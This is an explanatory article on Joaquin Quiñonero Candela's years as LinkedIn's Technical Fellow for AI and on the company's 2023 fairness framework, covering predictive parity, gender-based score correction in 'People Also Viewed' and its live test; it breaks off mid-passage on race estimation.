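# Joaquin Quiñonero Candela at LinkedIn: his role and public views on responsible AI, 2022 to 2024

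## What was his job at LinkedIn, and what experience did he bring to it?

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela is a machine-learning researcher and engineering leader who was Technical Fellow for AI at LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional networking company, from early 2022 to early 2024. He came from Facebook, where he built the group that put machine learning into the company's products and then led the technical side of its responsible AI work. Responsible AI is the work companies do to find and reduce harms from AI products, and it covers fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency and accountability. After LinkedIn he joined OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

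Quiñonero Candela worked at LinkedIn from February 2022 to March 2024, according to Stackforce's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, a talent-search site's copy of his professional profile. This is a weak source by itself, but his own later remarks fit those dates. In OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), a recorded talk from that July, he recalled "two wonderful years" at LinkedIn and thought he had been at OpenAI for less than a year and a half.

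While he held the job, he wrote in a short first-person biography, AI Commons' *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, that his focus was AI, "both the technology as well as ensuring its responsible use". So the job was wider than ethics or compliance, although most of the public material from these years concerns responsible use.

### What a technical fellow does

Large technology companies usually have two career ladders for engineers, one for managers and one for individual contributors. Managers rise by running bigger organisations, while individual contributors rise through technical judgement and influence over engineers who do not report to them. Fellow is at or near the top of the individual contributor ladder. The software company GitLab, in its handbook page *Engineering Fellow*, treats the role as equivalent to a vice president of engineering.

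LinkedIn uses the title in much the same way. It calls fellows "the pinnacle of the individual contributor track" in *Software Engineer, Infrastructure*, a 2026 advert for a fellow. The successful candidate would set the long-term technical agenda, establish engineering standards, advise executives, mentor the most senior engineers, and publish and speak on LinkedIn's behalf. The advert is good evidence about the grade, but LinkedIn wrote it for another field, two years after Quiñonero Candela left, so it is poor evidence about his own powers.

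His job may have combined elements of both ladders. The show notes for EqualAI's *Can we meet business goals AND attain responsible AI?*, a podcast interview from his time at LinkedIn, mention "the engineers he manages". That suggests he had people reporting to him, though the phrase is the producers' and could be imprecise.

He did not write code at LinkedIn, although he had an individual contributor's title. He first became a manager in 2009. When he returned to programming in 2025, he announced that he had made his last commit (a change saved to a shared codebase) 11 years earlier, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In the OpenAI talk he put the gap at 15 years. Both periods include his years at LinkedIn. He also said in the talk that his impostor syndrome had grown over his years in leadership, because he sat in meetings using jargon about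 things he had not built. He was talking about his whole management career and did not single out LinkedIn.

The strongest evidence of his standing at LinkedIn is *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023), which sets out the company's framework for fair AI. He is the first and corresponding author of the paper, which has eight authors. It contains commitments in LinkedIn's name ("We will measure and work to mitigate algorithmic bias"), and a company does not normally let staff publish those without approval. He therefore probably had a large part in shaping the policy. The public sources do not show whether he could impose it. They do not give the size of his team, the executive he reported to, or any product launch he had the power to stop.

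### How a recommendation system decides who gets seen

Much of LinkedIn runs on recommendation systems, software that chooses and ranks people, jobs or posts for each user by predicting what they will respond to. The company uses them to suggest jobs to job seekers, candidates to recruiters, articles to readers and new contacts to everyone.

These products work in similar ways. The company records what members do, such as which profiles they open and which connection requests they accept. Engineers train a model on those records to find which features of a person or an item tend to go with the outcome they care about. The model gives each new candidate a score that predicts the outcome, and the software sorts the candidates by score and displays the top of the list. The Belfer Center's *Technology Primer* (2022), a Harvard report that Quiñonero Candela co-wrote, describes social media feeds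 in these terms. Platforms train their models on billions of data points about the past activity of a user and similar users, then adjust for context such as the time of day or the device. The ordering strongly affects what people view. YouTube estimates that more than 70 percent of views on the site come from its recommendations rather than from searches or shared links.

When a LinkedIn member opens someone's profile, "People Also Viewed" lists other people the member might want to connect with or learn from. It is LinkedIn's second-largest source of traffic to profiles, according to Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, and it can show only a limited number of people. The model behind it used no information about the member viewing the profile.

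Suppose, with invented numbers, that three members compete for two places on a list. If LinkedIn showed each of them 100 times, Ana would gain 12 new connections, Ben 11 and Carl 10. Accurate scores would be 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10, so the list would show Ana first and Ben second. If the model scores women too low and gives Ana 0.09, her score is off by a quarter, but she drops off the list altogether. Carl takes second place, although fewer people would have connected with him than with Ana.

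If the model had scored all three a quarter too low, their scores would be 0.09, 0.0825 and 0.075, and the order would not change. In a ranked list, harm comes from errors that affect some people more than others. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues found such an error in the real product, where women formed more connections than men with similar scores. Scoring members too high can also harm them, since those recommended too often can attract spam and unwanted requests. A low score can be hard to correct, because a member who rarely appears has few chances to produce the clicks and connections that would raise it.

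### From ad clicks to responsible AI

Quiñonero Candela had worked on this sort of prediction long before he joined LinkedIn. After a doctorate in machine learning at the Technical University of Denmark and postdoctoral research in Germany, he joined Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England. When Microsoft launched its search engine Bing in 2009, he began working with the Bing team on ad relevance. He later led the teams for click prediction and auction optimisation, as Paul reported in *A Top Facebook AI Researcher Departs After Almost a Decade*.

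Quiñonero Candela and three colleagues wrote a 2010 conference paper on predicting clicks on search ads, which is listed on BibSLEIGH's bibliography page *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*. Advertisers typically pay a search engine only when somebody clicks, so the expected income from showing an ad is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the probability of a click. An ad with a $1 bid and a 5 percent chance of a click is worth 5 cents per showing, while one with a $2 bid and a 2 percent chance is worth 4 cents. The search engine should show the ad with the lower bid, but it needs accurate probabilities to identify it as the better choice. The paper's approach was Bayesian, meaning it represents uncertainty as probabilities and updates them as new data arrive.

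He moved to Facebook in 2012, again to work on advertising at first, and by the dates in the copied profile he ran its Applied Machine Learning group from 2014 to 2018. The group did applied research in language understanding, computer vision and augmented reality. It also built the single platform on which all of Facebook's products ran their AI, according to a biography from those years, Partnership on AI's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*. Such a platform gives product teams common tools to train, test and maintain models. That experience is useful for someone who later has to write a fairness policy for many models, since teams are unlikely to widely adopt a rule that each must implement from scratch.

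He moved towards responsible AI in April 2018, when, according to the copied profile, he started the Society and AI Lab, a new team that would develop tools and practices against algorithmic bias and unreliable models. In November 2019 he became Distinguished Technical Lead for Responsible AI, and he held that post until September 2021. MIT Media Lab's *Responsible AI with Joaquin Quiñonero Candela* (2021), the page for a talk he gave the month after he left, confirms the end date and describes the job as leading technical strategy. On paper, his last post at Facebook looks closer to the LinkedIn fellowship than his years leading a large engineering group do.

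Two remarks from his Facebook years suggest the outlook he brought to LinkedIn. In his profile entry for the responsible AI job, he called the work "no zero-sum game", because making a system more trustworthy almost always made it a better product. In his farewell post, which Paul quotes, he wrote that "Responsible AI is never fully defined and never done". He had no new job lined up then and said he also wanted to consider options outside AI, but about five months later he was at LinkedIn.

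### Posts outside LinkedIn

Quiñonero Candela's seat on Spain's advisory council on AI was the outside post that lasted longest into his time at LinkedIn. The Spanish government set up the council in July 2020. The official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2020), presents it as one of the main actions of a national AI strategy that was then close to completion. DaSCI (2020), an Andalusian research institute whose director also joined, described the council's work as analysis, advice and support for the government. The copied profile dates his membership from July 2020 to March 2024, which would cover his whole time at LinkedIn. The MIT and AI Commons biographies confirm that he was a member but give no dates.

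He was also a non-resident senior fellow in the Technology and Public Purpose Project at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs. The copied dates for the fellowship are December 2021 to June 2023. They fit his AI Commons biography, where he wrote, while at LinkedIn, that he had been a fellow "until recently".

The third post was on the board of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings technology companies together with civil-society groups and researchers. The Partnership announced his appointment as Facebook's director in *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* (2018), dated 7 November, although his profile gives August as the start. He was still on the board in October 2021, after he had left Facebook. According to his profile, he left the board in February 2022, the month he started at LinkedIn.

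These posts gave him regular contact with policy-makers. The sources that confirm them do not record what he advised.

### The public record of the LinkedIn years

Quiñonero Candela spoke and published in public only a few times during these two years. He was the second of five authors on the Harvard primer, which came out on 25 August 2022. It covers social media in general and was not a LinkedIn publication. The fairness paper followed in June 2023 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

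He also gave two podcast interviews. One was for In AI We Trust?, whose hosts are Miriam Vogel of the non-profit EqualAI and Kay Firth-Butterfield of the Centre for Trustworthy Technology. The show notes are undated but link to the Harvard primer, so the episode probably appeared after August 2022.

| Date | Source | Type | Whose views |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Belfer Center primer | Policy report | Joint, five authors |
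| June 2023 | Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues | Conference paper | Joint, eight authors, and LinkedIn's stated policy |
| LinkedIn years | Two podcast interviews, including EqualAI's | Spoken interviews | His own |
| LinkedIn years | AI Commons biography | Short profile | His own |
| July 2025 | OpenAI talk | Recorded talk | His own, looking back |

The paper has by far the most detail, but any given sentence in it may not be his personal opinion, because eight people signed it and it represents their employer's position. The interviews reflect his own views more directly but are much less precise. The biography and the 2025 talk are useful mainly for facts about the job.

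### After LinkedIn

At OpenAI he became Head of Preparedness, leading the team that tests models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Obsolete dates this to July 2024, after a first job on a small safety team, while the copied profile dates it to March. He stepped down in spring 2025, spent about three months as an intern on health-care AI, and was Head of Recruiting by that July. The latest job in the copied profile is a hands-on technical role from February 2026. OpenAI has since given the preparedness job to Dylan Scandinaro, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

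## What did he think a fair AI system should do, and who should decide?

Quiñonero Candela gave his fullest account of fairness from these years in the 2023 paper on LinkedIn's framework. He and his colleagues argue that people who get the same score from a fair model should do equally well in practice, whatever their gender or race. They treat making outcomes more equal as a task for the whole product, and they do not want engineers to make the hard choices alone.

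Quiñonero Candela had already co-authored *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) with 15 other Facebook staff. The paper divides responsibility between model and product in a similar way. He probably held that view himself and brought it to LinkedIn.

### Equality and equity in a recruiter's search

The LinkedIn paper gives the example of a recruiter whose search returns 80 men and 20 women, when women are 20 percent of the qualified people. Someone who understands fairness as equality, or treating people in the same position the same way, can accept this list because it matches women's share of the qualified. Someone who understands fairness as equity, which takes account of the disadvantages people start with, may object. Earlier barriers to training and promotion may be why women are only 20 percent of the qualified, and a list in the same proportions could carry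 that imbalance into the next round of hiring.

Each view roughly matches a statistical criterion. Equality fits predictive parity, which requires people with the same score to have the same real-world outcome rate in every group. Equity is closer to demographic parity, which requires the system to select or show each group at the same rate.

In an example with invented numbers, the search covers 500 men and 500 women. Only 80 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified, the model identifies them all correctly, and the recruiter has room for 100 names.

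| | List of the qualified | Balanced list |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women shown | 80 and 20 | 50 and 50 |
| Share of all men and of all women shown | 16% and 4% | 10% and 10% |
| Share of the men and of the women shown who are qualified | 100% and 100% | 100% and 40% |

The list of qualified people satisfies predictive parity but not demographic parity, and the balanced list does the reverse. The balanced list leaves out 30 qualified men and includes 30 unqualified women, so being on it no longer means the same thing for a woman as for a man.

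A better model would not remove the conflict, since this one makes no mistakes. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) puts the relationship into an equation that holds within each group. In the terms of this example, it reads:

share of those shown who are qualified × share of the group shown = share of the qualified who are shown × share of the group who are qualified

For women on the balanced list, that is 0.40 × 0.10 = 1.00 × 0.04. The last number is the base rate, which the model cannot change. It is 4 percent for women and 16 percent for men. Because these rates differ, if the system shows both groups at the same rate, at least one of the two remaining terms must also differ between them.

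LinkedIn had faced this choice before Quiñonero Candela arrived. In 2019 its researchers described a live system that balanced recruiters' search results by gender, as Bakalar and colleagues noted. Saint-Jacques, who worked on fairness at LinkedIn, told Fortune (2020) that companies should put as much effort into fair outcomes as into a fair process, because treating people the same way may not make their outcomes equal. The 2023 framework kept the aim of fair outcomes but separated it from the standard for models.

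### Who should make the choice

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues summarise their framework as "AI Fairness = Equal AI Treatment + Product Equity". Equal AI treatment is the default requirement for a model, and predictive parity is the main test. Product equity covers product, policy and design work aimed at fairer outcomes.

The formula rests on two positions. The first is that AI practitioners should not make consequential fairness trade-offs alone. In the invented example, an engineer could switch from the first list to the second, giving the places of 30 qualified men to 30 women, with a code change that few people outside the team would notice. The second is that a company has to address the product as well as the model. Accurate scores do little for candidates who have taken a career break if recruiters use a search filter that excludes them.

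In practice, this commits LinkedIn to measuring algorithmic bias and working to mitigate it, holding models to equal treatment by default, and pursuing equity through a product strategy that complements the models. Engineers then know which part of fairness is their job. The paper lists the lack of such clarity as one of three obstacles to fair AI at LinkedIn's scale, along with incompatible definitions of fairness and the differences between products.

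The paper presents the framework as an alternative to trading equality off against equity. That is true of the scores, which can stay accurate whatever the product team does with them, but less so of the final list, because a team that rebalances the list for equity still has to decide who loses a place. The framework moves that decision to people with a wider remit, where others can see and dispute it.

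Bakalar and colleagues are specific about who that should be. They divide fairness questions at Facebook into three levels:

- Product: whether the product's goals are fair, and how it should balance the interests of different people. Problems here may need product leaders to rethink the goals and move resources.
- Policy: whether the rules suit the experience of different groups. Policy staff can rewrite a rule that is too narrow.
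- Implementation: whether models and human reviewers apply the chosen rules and trade-offs equally well to everyone. Machine-learning engineers can fix a badly performing model.

They want the value judgements made at the first two levels, with advice from subject experts and from people who have experienced the harm in question. Facebook's public summary, *What AI fairness in practice looks like at Facebook*, also uses the word "disentangling" for separating implementation errors from policy and product choices, and the same verb is in the title of the LinkedIn paper.

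The LinkedIn paper concentrates on equal AI treatment, the engineers' half of the work, and covers product equity in less depth. Its choice of predictive parity as the default is also a value judgement rather than a technical one, even if it is made once for the whole company. A single default spares each team from choosing its own definition of fairness and lets outsiders criticise the choice.

In April 2024, the month after Quiñonero Candela left LinkedIn, his co-author Sakshi Jain was due to present this division as the company's approach at *An IDEA Seminar* (2024), run by the Molecular Foundry, a research centre in Berkeley, California.

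### What predictive parity demands of a model

Let Y be the real outcome, such as whether two members connect, A the member's demographic group, and Ŷ the model's score. Predictive parity is the condition that Y is independent of A given Ŷ. For any score s and any two groups a and b:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = s, A = b)

Under this condition, once you know a person's score, knowing their group does not help you predict the outcome any better. Other researchers call the condition sufficiency or between-group calibration. Strict calibration also requires that a score of 0.10 mean a 10 percent chance of the outcome.

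Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives 1,000 men and 1,000 women a score of 0.10 each. LinkedIn shows each of them once, and the men gain 80 connections and the women 120. The men's rate is 8 percent and the women's is 12 percent, so the model scores the men too high and the women too low, and it fails the test. Someone who checked only the overall figure would miss this, because 200 connections from 2,000 showings is exactly the 10 percent predicted.

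*Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical defence of calibration, argues that wrong scores matter because they have the same effect as different standards for different groups. If LinkedIn recommended everyone with a score of at least 0.10, the women at the cut-off would have a 12 percent chance of success and the men 8 percent. The system would therefore hold women to a higher standard, even if nobody intended it to.

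LinkedIn applies predictive parity to the people a model ranks. For the people who view the results, it uses a minimum quality of service test, which checks that recommendations work acceptably well for every group. Using different tests makes sense because ranked members compete for a limited number of places, so an error that favours one group harms another. A good list for one viewer does not make another's worse, and the main risk for viewers is that the model has learned too little about people like them to be useful.

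Moral philosophy only partly supports this arrangement. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) imagine two people, Ann and Bob, who use scores to choose films. A good film is worth +1 to them and a bad one −1, so a film with probability p of pleasing them has an expected value of 2p − 1, and they should watch it only if p is above 0.5. Ann's scores are accurate but Bob's are not, so he watches films he should skip and misses ones he would probably enjoy. If the system treats all men as it treats Bob, it discriminates against men.

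Equal error rates would not protect a man from worse recommendations. Suppose the system wrongly recommends bad films to men and women equally often, but men have a 10 percent chance of liking the films they are sent and women have a 40 percent chance. Each mistake then leaves a man worse off by 0.8 on average and a woman by 0.2.

Loi and Heitz contrast this with a judge who uses risk scores to decide on parole. In their example, the only harm is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. If this happens to men and women at the same rate, neither group is worse off, even when the scores are not equally calibrated. So their clearest case for calibration concerns people who use scores, while LinkedIn applies its version to the people being scored. The comparison is imperfect because Ann and Bob see a probability and act on it, whereas a LinkedIn viewer sees only an ordered list.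 Loi and Heitz support the idea behind LinkedIn's two tests, that the right test depends on how people use the scores, but they do not settle whether LinkedIn matched each test to the right people.

### The status quo objection

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues concede that a model can pass this test, predictive parity, and still preserve the status quo for disadvantaged people. It can also fail qualified people from groups with little past activity on the site.

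This is because the test compares averages. Say the model has little data about a group, and 100 of its members are each shown once. Twenty of them would succeed half the time and the other 80 only 5 percent of the time, which makes 14 successes. A model that cannot distinguish between them gives them all a score of 0.14, and it passes the test if members of other groups with that score also succeed 14 percent of the time. But the 20 strong candidates rank below everyone with a score of 0.15.

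A dishonest company could do this on purpose. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that wants to refuse loans to black applicants, so it scores people only by postcode and ignores their income and credit history. If black and white applicants within each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can turn away creditworthy black applicants who live in high-risk areas. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that calibration is desirable but does little to guarantee fair decisions. Corbett-Davies later co-wrote the Facebook paper on fairness with Quiñonero Candela, before the LinkedIn framework came out.

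Some critics also think the test is too easy. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt showed in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) that, under reasonable conditions, ordinary training already pushes a model towards group calibration. The closer the model comes to the best possible predictions, the less it can depart from calibration. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) concludes that requiring calibration would change existing decision-making little. LinkedIn's experience partly answers this criticism, because one of its own recommendation models failed the test in a live product. Since even a large, well-resourced company can fail the test, it is worth running even if the standard is low.

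A more basic problem lies in the outcomes the model learns to predict. *A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases* (2022) places predictive parity among the "status-quo preserving" measures. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) draws on legal scholarship to make a similar distinction between measures that avoid adding new bias and measures that try to change existing bias. Predictive parity is the first kind. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that if police are too quick to find that members of a minority have broken parole, a calibrated model can still repeat their judgement.

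The same could happen in recruitment. Suppose a model gives 100 men and 100 women the same score, and recruiters contact 30 of each, so the model passes. But if 40 of the women were suitable and recruiters overlooked 10 of them, while contacting every suitable man, the women should have scored higher. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, proves a general version of this. When recorded outcomes are wrong at different rates for different groups, a model that is fair according to those records will, except in special cases, be unfair when judged by the true outcomes. Errors that affect every group at the same rate do not cause this problem.

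### Exploration as a reply

The LinkedIn paper's proposed solution is exploration, in which the system departs from its usual ranking in a small share of sessions, for example 5 percent, and shows people it would otherwise have passed over. Their results then become new training data.

This example of the effect uses the 75/25 split from the paper's own hypothetical illustration, and the other numbers are invented. Suppose two groups are equally large and equally suitable, but past activity leads the model to give one group 75 percent of the places. In 1,000 sessions with ten places each, that group would get 7,500 places and the other group 2,500. If 50 of those sessions ignored the scores and divided their places evenly, the totals would be 7,375 and 2,625, and the other group's share would rise from 25 to just over 26 percent.

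Exploration would be a poor remedy if that tiny gain were its only benefit, but the larger gain has to come later. The 250 exploratory places for the overlooked group show how its members do when people can see them. If they do as well as the others, a retrained model can raise their scores, and the other 95 percent of sessions will change too.

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues admit that the illustration has limits, and real products would add more. With 250 places spread over thousands of members, the model learns something about the group but almost nothing about any one person. Viewers in the exploratory sessions also get results that the model predicts will suit them less well.

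Exploration helps with a lack of data, but not with prejudice among the people who supply the data. If recruiters ignore suitable women, showing recruiters more women will produce more data, and more reliable data, with the same bias. The reply is therefore good for members with little past activity but weak for members whom other users treat unfairly. For them, the framework has to rely on product equity, the half that the paper develops less.

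### Comparison with Meta and Google

Facebook's approach is the most similar to LinkedIn's. Bakalar and colleagues start from the harm that mistakes cause. In their example, a doctor decides which patients should have chemotherapy when nobody can be sure who has cancer. If missing a cancer is c times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the doctor minimises the total harm by treating everyone whose probability of cancer is above 1/(1 + c). With c = 4, the threshold is 20 percent.

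The threshold does not depend on how common the cancer is in a group. In the example, 26 percent of the women and 22 percent of the men have it, and the best rule for both is to treat anyone whose risk is above 20 percent. That rule misses 22 percent of cancers in women and 43 percent in men. Making the two figures equal would mean treating some men who are better off without treatment, or not treating some women who need it. This is the paper's main argument against equal error rates as a default.

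Both companies therefore compare people at the same predicted level and check whether real outcomes match. Facebook checks this at the threshold, because its main example is a system that removes bullying posts, and only posts near the threshold are in doubt. LinkedIn's ranked lists have no single threshold, so it needs scores to mean the same thing at every level. Facebook's approach also allows different thresholds for different groups if policy staff decide that a mistake does more harm to one of them.

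The papers differ more on how to fix unfair models. Bakalar and colleagues distrust methods that build a fairness rule into training, because unfair results are usually a symptom of another problem, such as missing data or a badly chosen target, which these methods can hide. LinkedIn's framework allows the use of demographic data to correct a biased model's scores, but only after a set of checks. These positions are compatible as long as the correction makes the scores more accurate.

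Google's published example uses a different test. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that finds material breaking a product's rules, so a false positive means action against a user who did nothing wrong. These errors were initially 5.3 times as common for one sensitive group as for everyone else, and 2.18 times as common for another. The researchers considered calibration important but wrote that "it does not reflect the experience of users". They instead compared false positive rates among items that human raters had found similarly close to breaking the rules.

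They then changed the training to discourage any correlation between the model's predictions and group membership. The new model's false positive rate for the first group was only 1.05 times the rate for other users. The gap also narrowed for the second group, to 1.11 times, but that group's own false positive rate did not fall, so its members were no less likely to be wrongly penalized.

Corbett-Davies and Goel used records from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, and deliberately made predictions for black defendants less accurate. The false positive rates of black and white defendants became equal only when the predictions for black defendants were barely better than chance.

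Still, Beutel and colleagues were measuring how often a model penalizes innocent users in each group, which predictive parity can miss. That rate matters to a user whose post is removed by mistake, and a calibrated model can make it much higher for one group than for another. Beutel and colleagues designed a method that suits yes-or-no decisions where it is clear who is harmed, and they warn that the effect on users is harder to judge when a product uses a continuous score. Most of LinkedIn's recommendations use such scores, which is a good reason for LinkedIn to have chosen a different test from Google's.

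## How did the fairness framework work on a live LinkedIn product?

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues tried their framework on "People Also Viewed", the profile-page list whose model scored women too low. Giving the model more information did little to close the gap, but adjusting its scores by gender removed it. In a test on real users, women then accepted a larger share of connection requests.

Gender was an awkward tool for this job. LinkedIn had committed itself to models that treat members alike, and a correction by gender handles women's scores differently from men's. The paper therefore sets out a justifiability framework, a series of checks for a team to work through before it uses demographic data to correct a biased model:

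1. Find the root cause of the bias.
2. Try to fix it without demographic data.
3. Use demographic data only as a last resort.
4. Test the correction for unintended consequences.
5. Put guardrails around it.

### The attempts without gender

Missing information was an obvious possible explanation for the results in People Also Viewed, because the model used no information about the person viewing the list. If women tend to have some quality that attracts connections and a model's data doesn't capture it, the model will score them like men who lack it.

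The team tested this offline, on past data, before changing what any member saw.

| Version of the model | Parity gap between women and men |
|---|---|
| Original model | 13.3% |
| With a broad set of added features | 13.1% |
| With one feature-selection method | 10.7% |
| With another feature-selection method | 11.8% |
| With gender-based post-processing | 0% |

Adding features barely narrowed the gap, so it probably wasn't caused simply by a shortage of features. Choosing them more carefully worked better but still left four-fifths of the gap.

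These results matter to the argument for using gender as well as to the engineering. In *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, a LinkedIn study from the same conference, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023) rank the ways of using group data from most to least preferable: not using it at all, using it only to check and tune a model, using it in training, and using it every time the model scores someone. They advise engineers to measure what they can achieve at each level, so that the results can justify moving to the next. The table provides these measurements for People Also Viewed.

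The difficulty extended beyond one product. Hsu and colleagues compared almost 400 variations of more than 20 methods on ten datasets, and found predictive parity hard to achieve without group data. They found a compromise in distributionally robust optimisation, which needs group data during training but not when the model scores people. It trains a model to handle unfavourable mixes of people instead of the average mix.

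### How the gender correction works

Post-processing leaves the model alone and changes the scores that come out of it. The aim is that, for every score s and each group a:

E[Y | Ŷ = s, A = a] = s

The symbols are the same as for predictive parity, except that Ŷ is now the corrected score and E means the average. The equation requires strict calibration within each gender, so a score of 0.10 must mean a 10 percent chance for both women and men.

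In the earlier invented case, 1,000 men and 1,000 women all score 0.10, but 8 percent of the men and 12 percent of the women gain a connection. The correction lowers the men's scores to 0.08 and raises the women's to 0.12. Engineers work out a similar adjustment at every other score, separately for men and women.

Hsu and colleagues prefer strict calibration to predictive parity alone because it also gives the score a plain meaning.

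The statistical method came from *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity* (DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues, 2022). Standard calibration tests assume that each observation is independent, which is rarely true on a social network. One member who looks at 50 profiles and connects with nobody adds 50 failures to the data, all reflecting one person's habits. Counting them as 50 separate pieces of evidence makes the result look more certain than it is. DiCiccio and colleagues built a test that accounts for this dependence and found that using it can significantly change the conclusion about a model.

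The correction is designed to bring the gap to zero, so the change in ranking quality is more informative than a gap of zero. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking quality as the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 50 percent and a perfect ranking 100. With the correction, AUROC for People Also Viewed rose from 65.1 to 66.3, so about 12 more pairs in every 1,000 were in the right order.

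Fairness therefore did not reduce accuracy in this case. Calibration methods usually preserve the ranking among women and the ranking among men. If this one did, the improvement came from how women were ranked relative to men, which is where the original model went wrong.

Post-processing also suits a company with many models. Engineers can add the correction without knowing how the model works, then compare results with and without it, whereas changing how a model trains requires detailed knowledge of that model. Hsu and colleagues consider this advantage important where one central team looks after responsible AI for the whole company. However, most such corrections require data on each person's group whenever they produce a score.

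### Is the correction itself unequal treatment?

If the model gives a man and a woman the same score, the correction then gives them different scores because of their gender. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues argue that this makes the treatment equal, because the same score did not mean the same thing for women and men until it was corrected.

This is a good answer to the suspicion that LinkedIn was simply favouring women. The correction raises women's scores only enough to match the outcomes they actually achieve, and if a model underrated men, it would raise their scores instead. LinkedIn's earlier system for recruiters worked differently. Behzad, Devic and colleagues report in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* that it filled each place with the best candidate from whichever group was most under-represented so far. If 30 percent of the relevant candidates were women,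 the first ten places would include three women. That system never compared women's scores with men's, whereas People Also Viewed corrects the scores so that they can be compared accurately, then ranks everyone by them.

The answer is weaker for individuals. Some of the 1,000 men in the example would do just as well as the women, but they still drop to 0.08 because of how the other men did. Any prediction from group averages has this problem, including the original model's. Still, discrimination law protects gender, and Hsu and colleagues describe the legal position on using such data as ambiguous, even for audits. That ambiguity is a practical reason to use demographic data only as a last resort, regardless of the philosophical argument.

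### The test on live users

The team then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to randomly chosen users and comparing them with users who kept the old one. The corrected ranking increased profile actions by 2 percent. It improved the product as well as fairness, which fits Quiñonero Candela's view when he was at Facebook that trustworthy systems are usually better products.

Greater visibility can also bring unwanted requests, so the test for unintended consequences measured how women responded to the extra attention. The share of connection requests they accepted rose from 20.3 to 23.4 percent, while replies and reports both fell slightly. The rise in acceptances and the fall in reports suggest that the attention was mostly welcome, though the fall in replies is weak evidence against this.

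Checks like this are useful because corrections made after training do not always work. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested six such corrections on systems that flag at-risk students, using 42,138 student records. None brought consistent gains, and improvements for one group came with new gaps for another. The researchers worked within limits set by outside vendors, while LinkedIn controlled its own model and could watch how users reacted.

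The response figures have no uncertainty intervals. If each request were independent, about 1,400 requests in each version would be enough to make the rise in acceptances from 20.3 to 23.4 percent statistically significant. A product this busy probably generated far more, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The small falls in replies and reports could easily be noise.

The two halves of the experiment may also have affected each other. Users with the old list and users with the new one can send requests to the same woman. If the new list brings her more requests, she may become choosier about all of them. The comparison would then misstate the effect of giving everyone the new list.

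The study also covered only one product and treated gender as binary, so its results don't cover members who are neither women nor men. Connections are convenient to study because they are frequent and quick to observe. A model that predicts who will get a job has fewer results to learn from, and they arrive more slowly, so a correction would be harder to estimate.

### Did LinkedIn launch it?

The paper reports an online experiment but does not clearly describe a full launch, so it is not evidence that every member now sees the corrected list.

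Later statements from the company do not settle the matter. In 2025 some women on LinkedIn said that presenting themselves as men had increased the reach of their posts by up to 700 percent, according to Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?*. Sakshi Jain, a co-author of the 2023 paper who had become head of responsible AI, replied that changing the gender on a profile "does not affect how your content appears in search or feed" (Business Report, 2025). Her reply did not cover People Also Viewed, which is part of neither search nor feed.

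A spokesperson went further and told The Independent, "Our algorithms do not use gender as a ranking signal". If that applied to the whole site, the correction was not running by then. But the spokesperson may have meant only posts in the feed, since the complaints were about those.

### Who gets to see the demographic data

Measuring a gap between women and men requires data on members' gender. LinkedIn separated the people who build a model from the demographic data used to test it. The product team supplies the model's scores and the outcomes that followed, and the responsible AI side supplies the demographic data. The product team gets back results for whole groups, so it can learn that its model underrates women without learning any member's gender.

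This separation is harder to maintain with a live correction than with a test, because a test needs the data only from time to time, while a gender correction needs it whenever the software ranks people. The last step of the framework, the guardrails, is therefore especially important. Without limits on its use, data obtained to remove a bias could later be used for something else.

Outsiders cannot easily repeat LinkedIn's test because they see neither the scores nor the outcomes. Behzad and colleagues audited recruiter search by collecting about 26,000 candidates from 78 queries and inferring gender from first names. They found minority groups under-represented near the top of many rankings. This finding concerns which candidates recruiters see, so it is more relevant to product equity than to predictive parity.

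### Extending the measurement to race

LinkedIn knows much less about its members' race and ethnicity. Self-ID, its voluntary demographic survey, covers about 6 percent of members in the United States, and the people who answer differ from those who do not. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) described a system for measuring algorithmic bias despite these gaps. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, June 2026) reported that the system was in use.

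Quiñonero Candela is not an author of the 2026 paper, which appeared more than two years after he left, but its acknowledgements thank him and two others for "leadership support". That support probably dates from the system's early development, since the first paper came out within months of his departure.

LinkedIn considered simpler methods, such as guessing members' race from the groups they associate with, but it did not want to assign anyone a race, and such affiliations are unreliable. It also tried adjusting the survey results statistically for who chose to answer. This correctly showed the direction of the bias but did not reliably measure its size.

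Instead, the system estimates probabilities from a member's surname and location, using US census tables:

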